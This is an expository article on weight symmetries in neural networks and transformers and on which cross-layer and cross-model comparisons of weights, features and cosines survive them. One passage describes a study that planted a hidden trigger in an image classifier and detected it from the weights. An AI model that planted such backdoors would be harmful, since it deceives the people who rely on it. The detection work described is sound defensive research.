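# When weights and features can be compared across layers and across models

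## What a comparison of weights or features assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, based on the numbers inside them as well as their behaviour. Much of the work consists of comparing these numbers between layers, between a model before and after further training, or between two models that started from different random seeds. But a network's internal numbers depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two networks can therefore produce the same output for every input even when their numbers are quite different, and a similarity between their numbers can be a coincidence.

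### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, and each layer uses them to turn the numbers it receives into the numbers it passes on. The vector of numbers at a given layer for a given input is called an activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. A layer's activations over a set of inputs form a representation of those inputs.

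Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each piece of text it processes. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Each of these components computes something from the stream and adds the result back. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out the normalisation steps, the stream after two layers is a plain sum:

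h₂ = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

The initial vector h₀ represents the input text. A component's read direction is the vector it uses to take a value from the stream, and a write direction is a vector it adds to the stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French". Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has such a direction. An activation is then roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

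The usual measure of agreement between two directions u and v is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

Even within one model, "the direction of a feature" can mean either the vector that represents the feature or the vector that detects it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular. They are guaranteed to align closely only if both vectors also have lengths near 1.

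### Two networks with one function

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results, and applies relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes 3·relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). Its twin has other weights:

| | Hidden weights | Output weight | Activation for input (1, 3) |
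|---|---|---|---|
| First network, neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| First network, neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Twin, neuron 1 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Twin, neuron 2 | (0.5, 0) | 6 | 0.5 |

The twin computes 0.5·relu(2x₂) + 6·relu(0.5x₁). Because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, this equals 0.5·2·relu(x₂) + 6·0.5·relu(x₁), which simplifies to relu(x₂) + 3·relu(x₁). The two networks therefore give the same output for every input. For example, both return 6 for (1, 3).

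Comparing the hidden weights of same-numbered neurons shows no similarity between the networks. Neuron 1 has weights (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 2) in the twin, so the dot product and cosine are both 0. Neuron 2 has weights (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), which also give 0. Both cosines become 1 when each neuron is paired with the differently numbered neuron that does the same job.

We can turn one network into the other by swapping its neurons, then scaling each neuron's hidden weights up or down and its output weight the opposite way to compensate. Both operations are symmetries, meaning that they change the weights without changing the output for any input. Transformers have other symmetries too, but the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports a proof that two-layer relu networks have only these two kinds, outside a degenerate case.

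Activations have the same problem. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), the hidden activations have a cosine of 0.71 in the first network and 0.24 in the twin. Using the cosine to measure how similar the inputs are "to the network" would therefore give two answers for one function.

If a symmetry can change the result of a comparison, the result is not by itself evidence about the function. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state that any quantity computed from a network's internals is a property of the parameterisation, not of the model, if a function-preserving change of weights alters it.

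A change of coordinates affects read and write directions in opposite ways. In the example, the neuron that handles x₁ reads with weight 1 and writes with weight 3 in the first network, while its twin reads with 0.5 and writes with 6. In the general form given by Yao and colleagues, a matrix A that transforms the activations also transforms the write directions, while the read directions need the inverse transpose of A to keep every reading the same. Suppose that A adds three times the first coordinate to the second. A write direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 3), and a read direction (1, 0) is unchanged. Their dot product is still 1, so the computation is the same, but their cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.32.

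Trained networks show the same effect. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix, and put the inverse into the classifier that follows. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list), or one or two replacements in a list of ten. The setup somewhat favours Cain's thesis, because a relu layer cannot absorb an arbitrary matrix into its own weights and Cain had to insert the matrix as an additional step. The drop from 0.71 to 0.24 in the toy example needs no such step.

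Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a common method of counting the meaningful dimensions in a set of activations, using changes that language models do permit. The method compares the activations' variance along each principal direction with that of a copy in which each coordinate's values are shuffled separately. Rotating the coordinates leaves the real variances unchanged but alters the shuffled copy. In a control that isolated this effect, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages. The counts were also used to decide whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, and the rotations flipped a median of 26% of those yes-or-no decisions. Repeating the shuffle with a new random seed, without rotating the coordinates, flipped none of 1,200.

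A fair objection to the rule is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model the researcher actually has. Yao and colleagues accept this, but answer that the fact is only about those weights and the training run that produced them. They argue that anyone who claims more has to show that the geometry recurs across seeds and training runs.

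### Three grounds for a comparison

A comparison can rely on shared coordinates, an invariant quantity, or a map fitted to one set of data and tested on another.

**Shared coordinates**, where they exist, are the easiest basis for a comparison. All layers of a transformer add to one residual stream, which gives their write directions a common set of axes. A fine-tuned model (a copy trained further) starts with its parent's weights. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) allow on similar grounds that a direct cosine between weight matrices may work for snapshots from one training run, because a training step does not reshuffle the weights arbitrarily. They expect it to fail for models trained separately. Having the same number of coordinates does not guarantee that the coordinates mean the same thing, and Yao and colleagues object even to carrying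 a direction from one layer's residual stream to another's without stating the map.

An **invariant** is a quantity that no symmetry changes. In the toy example, rescaling cannot change the product of each neuron's output weight and the length of its hidden weights. These products are 3 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 3 in the twin. In practice, a quantity is nearly always invariant to some changes and not others. Rotating the whole space or rescaling it uniformly preserves cosine similarity, but stretching it along one axis does not. Of these changes, only rotation preserves distances. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) applies this idea to scores computed from weights alone to judge how well a layer has trained. It argues that a score should not be expected to predict a layer's quality if changing the weights can alter the score without altering the network's function. One weights-only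 score, an exponent fitted to the eigenvalues of a weight matrix, is unchanged by rescaling because its standard estimator uses only ratios of eigenvalues.

The outputs are invariant by definition, but a researcher can only sample them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier with a hidden trigger, a small black diamond that made it label any picture as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images does not reveal the trigger. Their measure, tensor similarity, is computed from the weights and unaffected by symmetries, and it detected the change. It requires a special architecture that uses multiplication in place of the usual nonlinear functions. They argue that ordinary networks do not appear to allow a measure that is independent of data, invariant and practical to compute.

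**A fitted map** translates one network's coordinates into another's. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five networks on handwritten digits from different seeds and used a Procrustes fit to find the rotation that brought one network's activations closest to another's. Their main results use 1,000 or 5,000 images for the fit and 2,000 separate images for evaluation, with a reconstruction error of about 13%. They also tried fits with 100 and 500 images, which are too few to determine the whole rotation because the layers have 512 neurons. Part of the rotation in those fits is therefore arbitrary.

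The separate test data matter because a flexible enough map can create the resemblance it is supposed to detect. Yao and colleagues cite the extreme case, which Kornblith and others described in 2019. If a layer has at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs, an unrestricted linear map can generally transform any representation exactly into any other, so a perfect fit on that sample is not evidence that the two representations are similar.

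### Four claims that depend on the answer

Several common claims in interpretability need one of these grounds, and researchers do not always state which one. Many of these claims concern features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An SAE detects a feature with an encoder direction and adds it back with a decoder direction.

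The claim that a feature persists through the layers means different things depending on how features are matched. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) pairs each feature with the one at another layer whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. This assumes that the layers share coordinates. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) instead correlates feature activations, and finds that plain duplication from one layer to the next is fairly common. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, a high decoder cosine shows that two features write in similar directions, but not that they are active on the same text or that the earlier one contributes to the later one.

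The claim that two models trained from different seeds share a feature needs either a fitted map between the models or a comparison of when the two features activate on the same inputs, which does not depend on either model's axes. A cosine between the raw directions is uninformative, as it was for the twin networks, because the models have no common numbering of neurons.

Inherited coordinates help support the claim "fine-tuning changed this", provided that training has not rotated the whole representation. If it has, every feature will appear to have changed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tests this assumption on a language model that had also learned to take images. On text, the SAE decoder directions stayed close to those of the original model at every layer. On images, they diverged in the early layers and aligned again in deeper ones. Randomly initialised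 SAEs, the baseline, showed almost no correlation. Only the text features were stable enough to serve as the main dictionary for the comparison.

The best-known version of the claim that models represent the world alike is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, which holds that models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve. How well it holds up depends on which invariant is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original trend appeared in a measure of whether models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, but was very weak under another standard score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. After they corrected for this, the agreement about neighbours remained, but most of the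 global similarity disappeared.

### Function, representation and mechanism

Two networks can be alike in function, representation or mechanism. They have the same function if they give the same output for every input. They have the same representation, up to a stated class of coordinate changes, if a change in that class turns one network's activations into the other's. They have the same mechanism if they reach the output through the same intermediate steps. The toy twins are alike in all three ways if the stated class includes reordering and positive rescaling.

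Function is the easiest to compare. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, observe that the outputs of two classifiers have fixed meanings, since the same output is the score for "dog" in both, whereas hidden neurons have no such labels. If the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final classification layer. Representations can differ without the outputs differing, although function does constrain representation under some conditions.

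Models can compute nearly the same function using different mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96% accurate, and scored how hard it was to tell two groups of variants apart by their representations alone, with 1 meaning impossible. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

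Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John hands over a drink. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different internal circuits for this task. The score was 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were closer to particular GPT-2 models than the difference in circuits would suggest, and Sun and Toneva offer only a tentative explanation.

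## Weight changes that leave a transformer's function unchanged

The toy network had two symmetries, reordering and rescaling. A transformer has more, because many of its weight matrices multiply each other with no nonlinear function in between. If a network uses two matrices X and Y only through their product YX, then replacing X by GX and Y by YG⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix G (one that another matrix can undo). Most of a transformer's symmetries are cases of this rule, but different parts of the architecture allow different matrices G.

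### Neurons in the MLP

A standard MLP computes W₂σ(W₁x). Each row of W₁ is a neuron's read direction, the matching column of W₂ is its write direction, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Because σ is the same for all neurons, their order does not matter. For any permutation matrix P, which only reorders entries,

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The activation function σ determines which rescalings leave the network's function unchanged. With relu, the toy network's rescaling works for any positive factor c. With tanh, as Zhao and colleagues note, only the sign can change, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With GELU, the smooth relative of relu used in GPT-2, neither change preserves the function.

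Llama-style language models use a gated MLP, which gives each neuron two read directions and multiplies the two readings:

W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Only the gate passes through σ, so, as Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, we can multiply a neuron's row of W_up by c and its column of W_down by 1/c without changing the function, if we leave the gate unchanged. Negative values of c also work, because this branch is linear. The sign of a gated neuron's write direction is therefore arbitrary, and a cosine of −1 between the write directions of two gated neurons does not by itself mean that the neurons have opposite effects.

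### Attention heads

An attention head multiplies the stream vector x at the receiving position by a query matrix W_Q, and the vector y at each source position by a key matrix W_K. Up to a constant factor, the dot product of the resulting query and key is the attention score:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

The softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors W_V y, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream. Queries, keys and values are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries.

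The simplest symmetry is the order of the heads, which does not matter because the layer adds their outputs together. Within a head, the score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so any invertible matrix A can go between them:

W_Q → A W_Q and W_K → A⁻ᵀ W_K, because (A W_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ AᵀA⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Some works list only rotations for this pair. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) does so because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys, and a rotation is its own inverse transpose.

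A second invertible matrix B can go between values and outputs:

W_V → B W_V and W_O → W_O B⁻¹

The only operation between these two matrices is a weighted average over positions. Multiplying every value by B therefore multiplies the average by B, and multiplying the result by B⁻¹ recovers the original average.

A query-key pair is redundant only in the choice of A, which has d² free numbers for a head with d-entry queries. Using a single matrix for both queries and keys would restrict the scores a head can produce. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) shows that the score of x for y would then always equal the score of y for x, and no position could give itself a negative score.

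Bias terms, the constants that some models add to queries, keys and values, must change along with the matrices. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that some biases have no separate effect. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. This argument fails with the rotary encoding described below, where the added amount depends on distance. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a value bias adds a fixed vector to the head's output. After the output projection, this vector is added to the output bias, so only their sum affects the result.

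*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that any two attention layers with the same function, and without biases or rotary encoding, differ only in head order, A and B. The theorem requires that all matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product, which is true of almost all weight settings. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of weight changes that preserve the function of a whole deep model.

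### Rotary position encoding and grouped queries

The widely used rotary position encoding (RoPE) tells a head how far apart two positions are. It divides the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Each plane has its own speed. In the dot product the two rotations combine into one, R(n), which depends only on the distance n:

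score(x, y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(n) W_K y

R(n) now stands between Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ, which cancel only if A⁻ᵀ commutes with R(n) at every distance n. Yao and colleagues derive the matrices that meet this condition, which rotate and stretch each plane separately and cannot mix planes that turn at different speeds. For a head with 128-entry queries, this leaves A with 128 free parameters instead of 128² = 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that almost all weight settings allow no further freedom in the query and key weights. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a position vector to the layer's input and leaves all the symmetries intact. Neither encoding affects B.

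The remaining freedom can still change cosines between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which have two planes each, have a cosine of 0. If we double the first plane of every key and halve the first plane of every query, all scores stay the same, but the keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.6.

Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further. To save memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the same A must apply to the whole group. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups, with 128-entry queries. Morrow calculates that grouping alone cuts a layer's query-key freedom from 1,048,576 numbers to 131,072. With RoPE as well, Morrow's formula gives 8 × 128 = 1,024.

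Heads in a group must also share B, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes for rotations, but RoPE does not restrict B. The value-output side therefore keeps 131,072 free parameters per layer, over 99% of the continuous freedom inside attention. Grouping also limits how heads can be reordered. Heads can swap places within their group, and whole groups can swap places, but a head cannot move to another group on its own.

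### The residual stream

Suppose first that a transformer has no normalisation. Every component reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. The embedding, which turns the input text into vectors, only writes. The unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next word, only reads. For any invertible M, we can change all of these matrices at once:

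W_write → M W_write and W_read → W_read M⁻¹

The stream vector h becomes Mh, but each component still receives the same input, since W_read M⁻¹Mh = W_read h. This works even though the MLP contains a nonlinear function. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, for rotations, that the read matrix cancels the change before that function acts and the write matrix reapplies it afterwards.

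All layers must use the same M. Each layer adds its output u to a stream h that otherwise passes through unchanged, and Mh + Mu equals M(h + u) only because both terms are multiplied by the same matrix. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, uses a different rotation at each layer, but it has to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream forward, which changes the architecture.

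In practice, most transformers normalise the stream before a component reads it. RMSNorm, a common choice, rescales the vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ n(h), where n(h) = √d h/|h|

Here d is the number of coordinates in the stream. Applying the gains is the same as multiplying by the matrix diag(g), so we can fold them into the next read matrix by replacing W_read with W_read diag(g) and setting all gains to 1. This leaves only n(h). A rotation U does not change the length of h, so n(Uh) = U n(h), and the next read matrix can undo U. A uniform stretch of h does not change n(h), because the division cancels it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that a read matrix can absorb no other linear change. The allowed changes to the stream are therefore no longer all invertible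 matrices M, but only those of the form M = cU, a rotation times a number.

In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) list only one kind of change to the residual stream, a single reordering of its coordinates across all layers, which is much more restrictive than a general rotation. They leave the gains in place, and a general rotation would change the function when each coordinate has its own gain. They also state that their list is not the largest possible. Even a rotation that preserves the function can change the course of further training, because optimisers such as Adam treat each coordinate separately. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *ARO*.

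LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical test in which rotating a vector, normalising it and rotating it back matched normalising it directly to within 0.000002 for RMSNorm, but was off by up to 0.92 for LayerNorm. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives that the rotations that still leave the function unchanged with LayerNorm are those that keep the all-ones direction in place.

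In a transformer with LayerNorm, adding the same constant to every coordinate of a component's write direction also leaves the function unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. This change can alter the cosine between two write directions. For example, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0, but adding 1 to every coordinate gives (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.45. A comparison of write directions in such a model should therefore subtract each vector's mean first.

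We can also convert the model. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm, in effect, as

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ n(Ch) + b

where C is the matrix that subtracts the mean and b is a learned offset. Folding C into the write matrices, and g and b into the read matrices and their biases, turns the network into an RMSNorm network with the same function, and all rotations become available.

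Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant numbers in GPT-2, about 1.3% of the model's parameters. The count covers the matrices A and B and the rotations of the stream, and about four-fifths of it comes from the attention heads. Although these numbers are a small share of the parameters, they affect every entry of the matrices they act on.

### What survives

Some quantities stay the same under all of these changes, and others under only some. François and Ravera name the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V as the invariants of an attention head, since neither A nor B affects them. With RoPE, the first product becomes a family of products W_QᵀR(n)W_K, one for each distance n between tokens.

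Changing the residual stream's basis by an invertible matrix M turns W_O W_V into M W_O W_V M⁻¹ and W_QᵀW_K into M⁻ᵀW_QᵀW_K M⁻¹. Two heads in the same model share the same M, so their products can be compared directly. For two separately trained models, only quantities that M does not change can be compared without fitting a map.

The table shows the effect of changing the stream's basis, with gains folded into the read matrices.

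| Quantity | Same under any invertible M? | Same under a rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score for given inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Dot product of a read and a write direction | Yes | Yes |
| Eigenvalues of W_O W_V | Yes | Yes |
| Singular values of W_QᵀW_K or W_O W_V | No | Yes |
| Cosine of two write directions, or of two read directions | No | Yes |
| Individual entries of either product | No | No |

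The pairing of a read direction r with a write direction w survives because the two change in opposite ways:

(M⁻ᵀr)·(Mw) = rᵀM⁻¹Mw = r·w

The pairing measures how strongly one component's output feeds another component's input. Murphy and Brostow state that only such pairings are intrinsic to the network under a general change of basis. Two rescalings still affect a pairing's size. The factor c of a relu or gated neuron changes the length of that neuron's write direction, and uniformly stretching the stream in a normalised model multiplies all pairings by the same number.

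### Why a cosine needs more than a pairing

M can change the cosine between two write directions, because the cosine involves no read direction whose change would cancel M. For example, let M = diag(1, 3), which triples the second coordinate. The write directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. M turns them into (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose dot product is −8 and whose lengths are both √10, so their cosine becomes −0.8.

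Under the inverse transpose, diag(1, 1/3), the read direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/3), and its dot products with the two write directions are still 2 and 0. The same holds for every other read direction, so no component receives a different signal. But the cosine between the read directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0 to 0.8, so the same change of basis that makes the write directions look opposed makes the read directions look similar.

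Without normalisation, then, these cosines are not properties of the function. RMSNorm, however, rules out this M. For a stream vector along either axis, M changes at most the length, which normalisation removes, so any compensating change to the next read matrix would have to leave vectors along both axes unchanged. But the stream vector (1, 1) normalises to (1, 1) without M and to (0.45, 1.34) with it, and no matrix that leaves both axes unchanged can turn the second result into the first.

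This works only if the gains are part of the read matrix. If they are separate, multiplying the gains by (1, 3) and dividing the columns of the read matrix by the same numbers leaves the transformer's function unchanged, as Wolanowsky and colleagues note for any such rescaling. But the cosines between the raw rows of the read matrix change, just as in the example.

Murphy and Brostow conclude that a normalised model's function determines its angles. Their proof covers linear changes of basis, but not a second network that computes the same outputs through different steps. They also point out that normalisation constrains one model at a time, so it cannot explain why two separately trained models would have similar angles.

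An angle can also be well defined without having a useful meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), chose a way of measuring angles on different grounds. They started from concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, and looked for an inner product (a generalised dot product) that puts the directions of such concepts at right angles. They called it the causal inner product, and estimated it from the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score words:

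⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. A change of basis alters u, v and Σ, but their inner product stays the same. In the example, suppose (1, 1) and (1, −1) come from a set of vectors whose covariance matrix is the identity. M changes the covariance to diag(1, 9). The inner product of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is then 1 − 9/9 = 0, as before.

Normalisation and the causal inner product both give angles that stay unchanged under the permitted changes of basis, but the two methods generally give different angles. The ordinary cosine follows from how the network processes its residual stream, while the causal inner product relies on an assumption about concepts. Yao and colleagues report an objection to the causal inner product by Golechha and others. Directions in a high-dimensional space are often nearly at right angles already, and multiplying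 by an inverse covariance can produce right angles by itself. Finding two concepts at right angles under this inner product is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as independent.

### Comparisons that the symmetries rule out

The raw query matrices of two heads cannot be compared entry by entry, even within one layer. Each head has its own arbitrary A, so the cosine between the fifth rows of two query matrices depends on two arbitrary choices. The products W_QᵀW_K avoid this problem, as do the subspaces that the heads read from, because A mixes the rows of W_Q without changing their span. With RoPE, A cannot mix planes, so even the two rows for each plane span a fixed subspace. Query heads in the same group are a partial exception because they share one A.

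Vectors inside a single head have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. They do not dispute that it works, but show that two weight settings with the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. Its cosines therefore cannot explain what the head computes. They propose measuring instead how much the attention score changes, on average over the queries q, when one key replaces the other:

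d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))²

This measure depends only on dot products of queries and keys, so A has no effect on it. If the queries are spread evenly in all directions, the measure is proportional to the ordinary squared distance between the keys.

The size of a single matrix, or of its gradient (how fast the loss changes with its entries), is also an unreliable basis for comparison. Kim ranked the heads of trained models by gradient size, a common measure of importance, before and after multiplying the query matrices by chosen factors and dividing the key matrices by the same factors. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the two lists of the top three heads typically had only one head in common. Kim also removed 22 heads from a classifier according to each ranking. The two selections differed in four heads, and the resulting models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Before pruning,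 the models made identical predictions.

That was the largest gap in 14 such pruning tests, and Kim chose the rescaling factors deliberately. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices, so training leaves a much milder imbalance than Kim's factors created. But even the mildest rescalings Kim tested changed some rankings and some choices of which heads to remove.

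## Comparing across the layers of one model

Because all layers share one residual stream, directions at layer 3 and layer 9 are vectors in the same space. We can therefore meaningfully measure how strongly one layer's output feeds another layer's input. But the same direction can represent different things at different depths, so we need experiments to determine across which layers its meaning stays the same.

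### The argument for a shared space

Suppose that a neuron at layer 3 has activation a and write direction w, and that a neuron at layer 9 has read direction r. Three properties of the architecture connect them:

- Each layer adds its output to the stream. The layer-3 neuron therefore contributes the vector aw.
- Skip connections carry the stream past each later layer without multiplying it by a matrix. The vector aw is therefore still part of the sum at layer 9.
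- The layer-9 neuron takes its value from the stream by a dot product, which acts on each part of the sum separately.

Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron's reading of the stream h is

r·h = a(r·w) + r·(everything that other components wrote)

The pairing r·w therefore measures a direct connection between the two neurons, even with five layers in between. This depends on the skip connections. SliceGPT inserts matrices into them, so the pairing there would have to include every inserted matrix between the two layers.

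A direct connection in the weights does not guarantee that a signal arrives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The paper reports hints that some components do this, such as MLP neurons whose write directions are almost opposite to their read directions. If a layer-3 neuron with activation a = 2 writes along w, and r is the read direction at layer 9 with r·w = 0.5, the neuron adds 1 to the reading there. If a neuron at layer 6 then writes −2w, the two contributions cancel, although r·w is still 0.5.

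Normalisation also rescales the whole stream, so the vector aw has less effect on a later reading if the stream has grown in the meantime.

### Virtual weights and composition scores

For two whole layers, the pairings form a matrix:

virtual weights = W_read (layer 9) × W_write (layer 3)

Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights because they act like weights that connect the two layers directly. Like the individual pairings, they do not depend on the stream's basis.

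Many virtual weights are nonzero without serving any purpose. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every coordinate, and the later layers have another 100. That many read and write directions cannot all be orthogonal, so a small virtual weight may result only from their overlap.

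For attention heads, Elhage and colleagues summarise the connection in one number, the composition score. The version for keys is

K-composition = |W_QᵀW_K W_O W_V| / (|W_QᵀW_K| |W_O W_V|)

Here W_Q and W_K belong to the later head, W_O and W_V belong to the earlier one, and |·| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score measures how much the later head's keys draw on what the earlier head writes. The score for queries replaces W_QᵀW_K with its transpose, and the score for values replaces it with the later head's W_O W_V. Rotating the stream leaves all three scores unchanged, but a general change of basis changes the norms and therefore the scores.

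The score is never exactly zero in practice, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. If the orientation of a matrix Y is random relative to X, the average of |XY|² is |X|²|Y|²/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. Random matrices therefore score about 1/√d on average, regardless of head size. With 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, the average is about 0.036.

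The highest possible score is 1, but only rank-one matrices can reach it. For two heads with 64-entry keys and values whose matrices have equal singular values, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125 when the later head reads exactly the subspace that the earlier one writes to. A score of 0.1 can therefore indicate a strong connection.

Elhage and colleagues applied the scores to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The clearest connection was K-composition between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token (a word or piece of a word) and several second-layer induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They can do this because the first-layer head has already recorded at each position which token came before it.

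The original diagram showed no other significant composition, but the software had mistakenly reordered the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Before the correction, Elhage and colleagues had also remarked that most heads score well below random matrices, which would mean that heads tend to avoid each other's subspaces.

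They tested V-composition separately by recording the attention weights, holding them fixed, and removing the signals that pass through the value matrices of two heads in succession. This changed the loss only slightly, which agrees with the low V-composition scores. The test cannot rule out Q- or K-composition, because these act through the attention weights that it holds fixed.

### Reading intermediate layers as words

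Virtual weights show that a later layer can read a direction, but not that the direction means the same thing at both depths. The unembedding offers a way to test this, because its read directions have known meanings. Each of its rows gives the score, or logit, of one token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to the stream at an intermediate layer ℓ:

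logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

*U-Space* (2026) notes that the lens treats all the layers after the one it reads as the identity, in effect skipping them. If directions kept their meaning across layers, the readout at an early layer would be a sensible list of words.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One question had the answer "red" and required identifying Mars as an intermediate step. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers below 58% of the model's depth.

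The tuned lens corrects for depth by fitting a separate map at each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output well, but it may not accurately show what the layer represents. On the Mars question, its top word was "red" from 38% depth onwards, and "Mars" never came first.

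The lens's success in the earliest layers is especially misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found that A_ℓ was close to the identity there, and that nearly all the improvement over the logit lens came from b_ℓ. Since b_ℓ is the same for every input, that improvement did not come from information in the activation.

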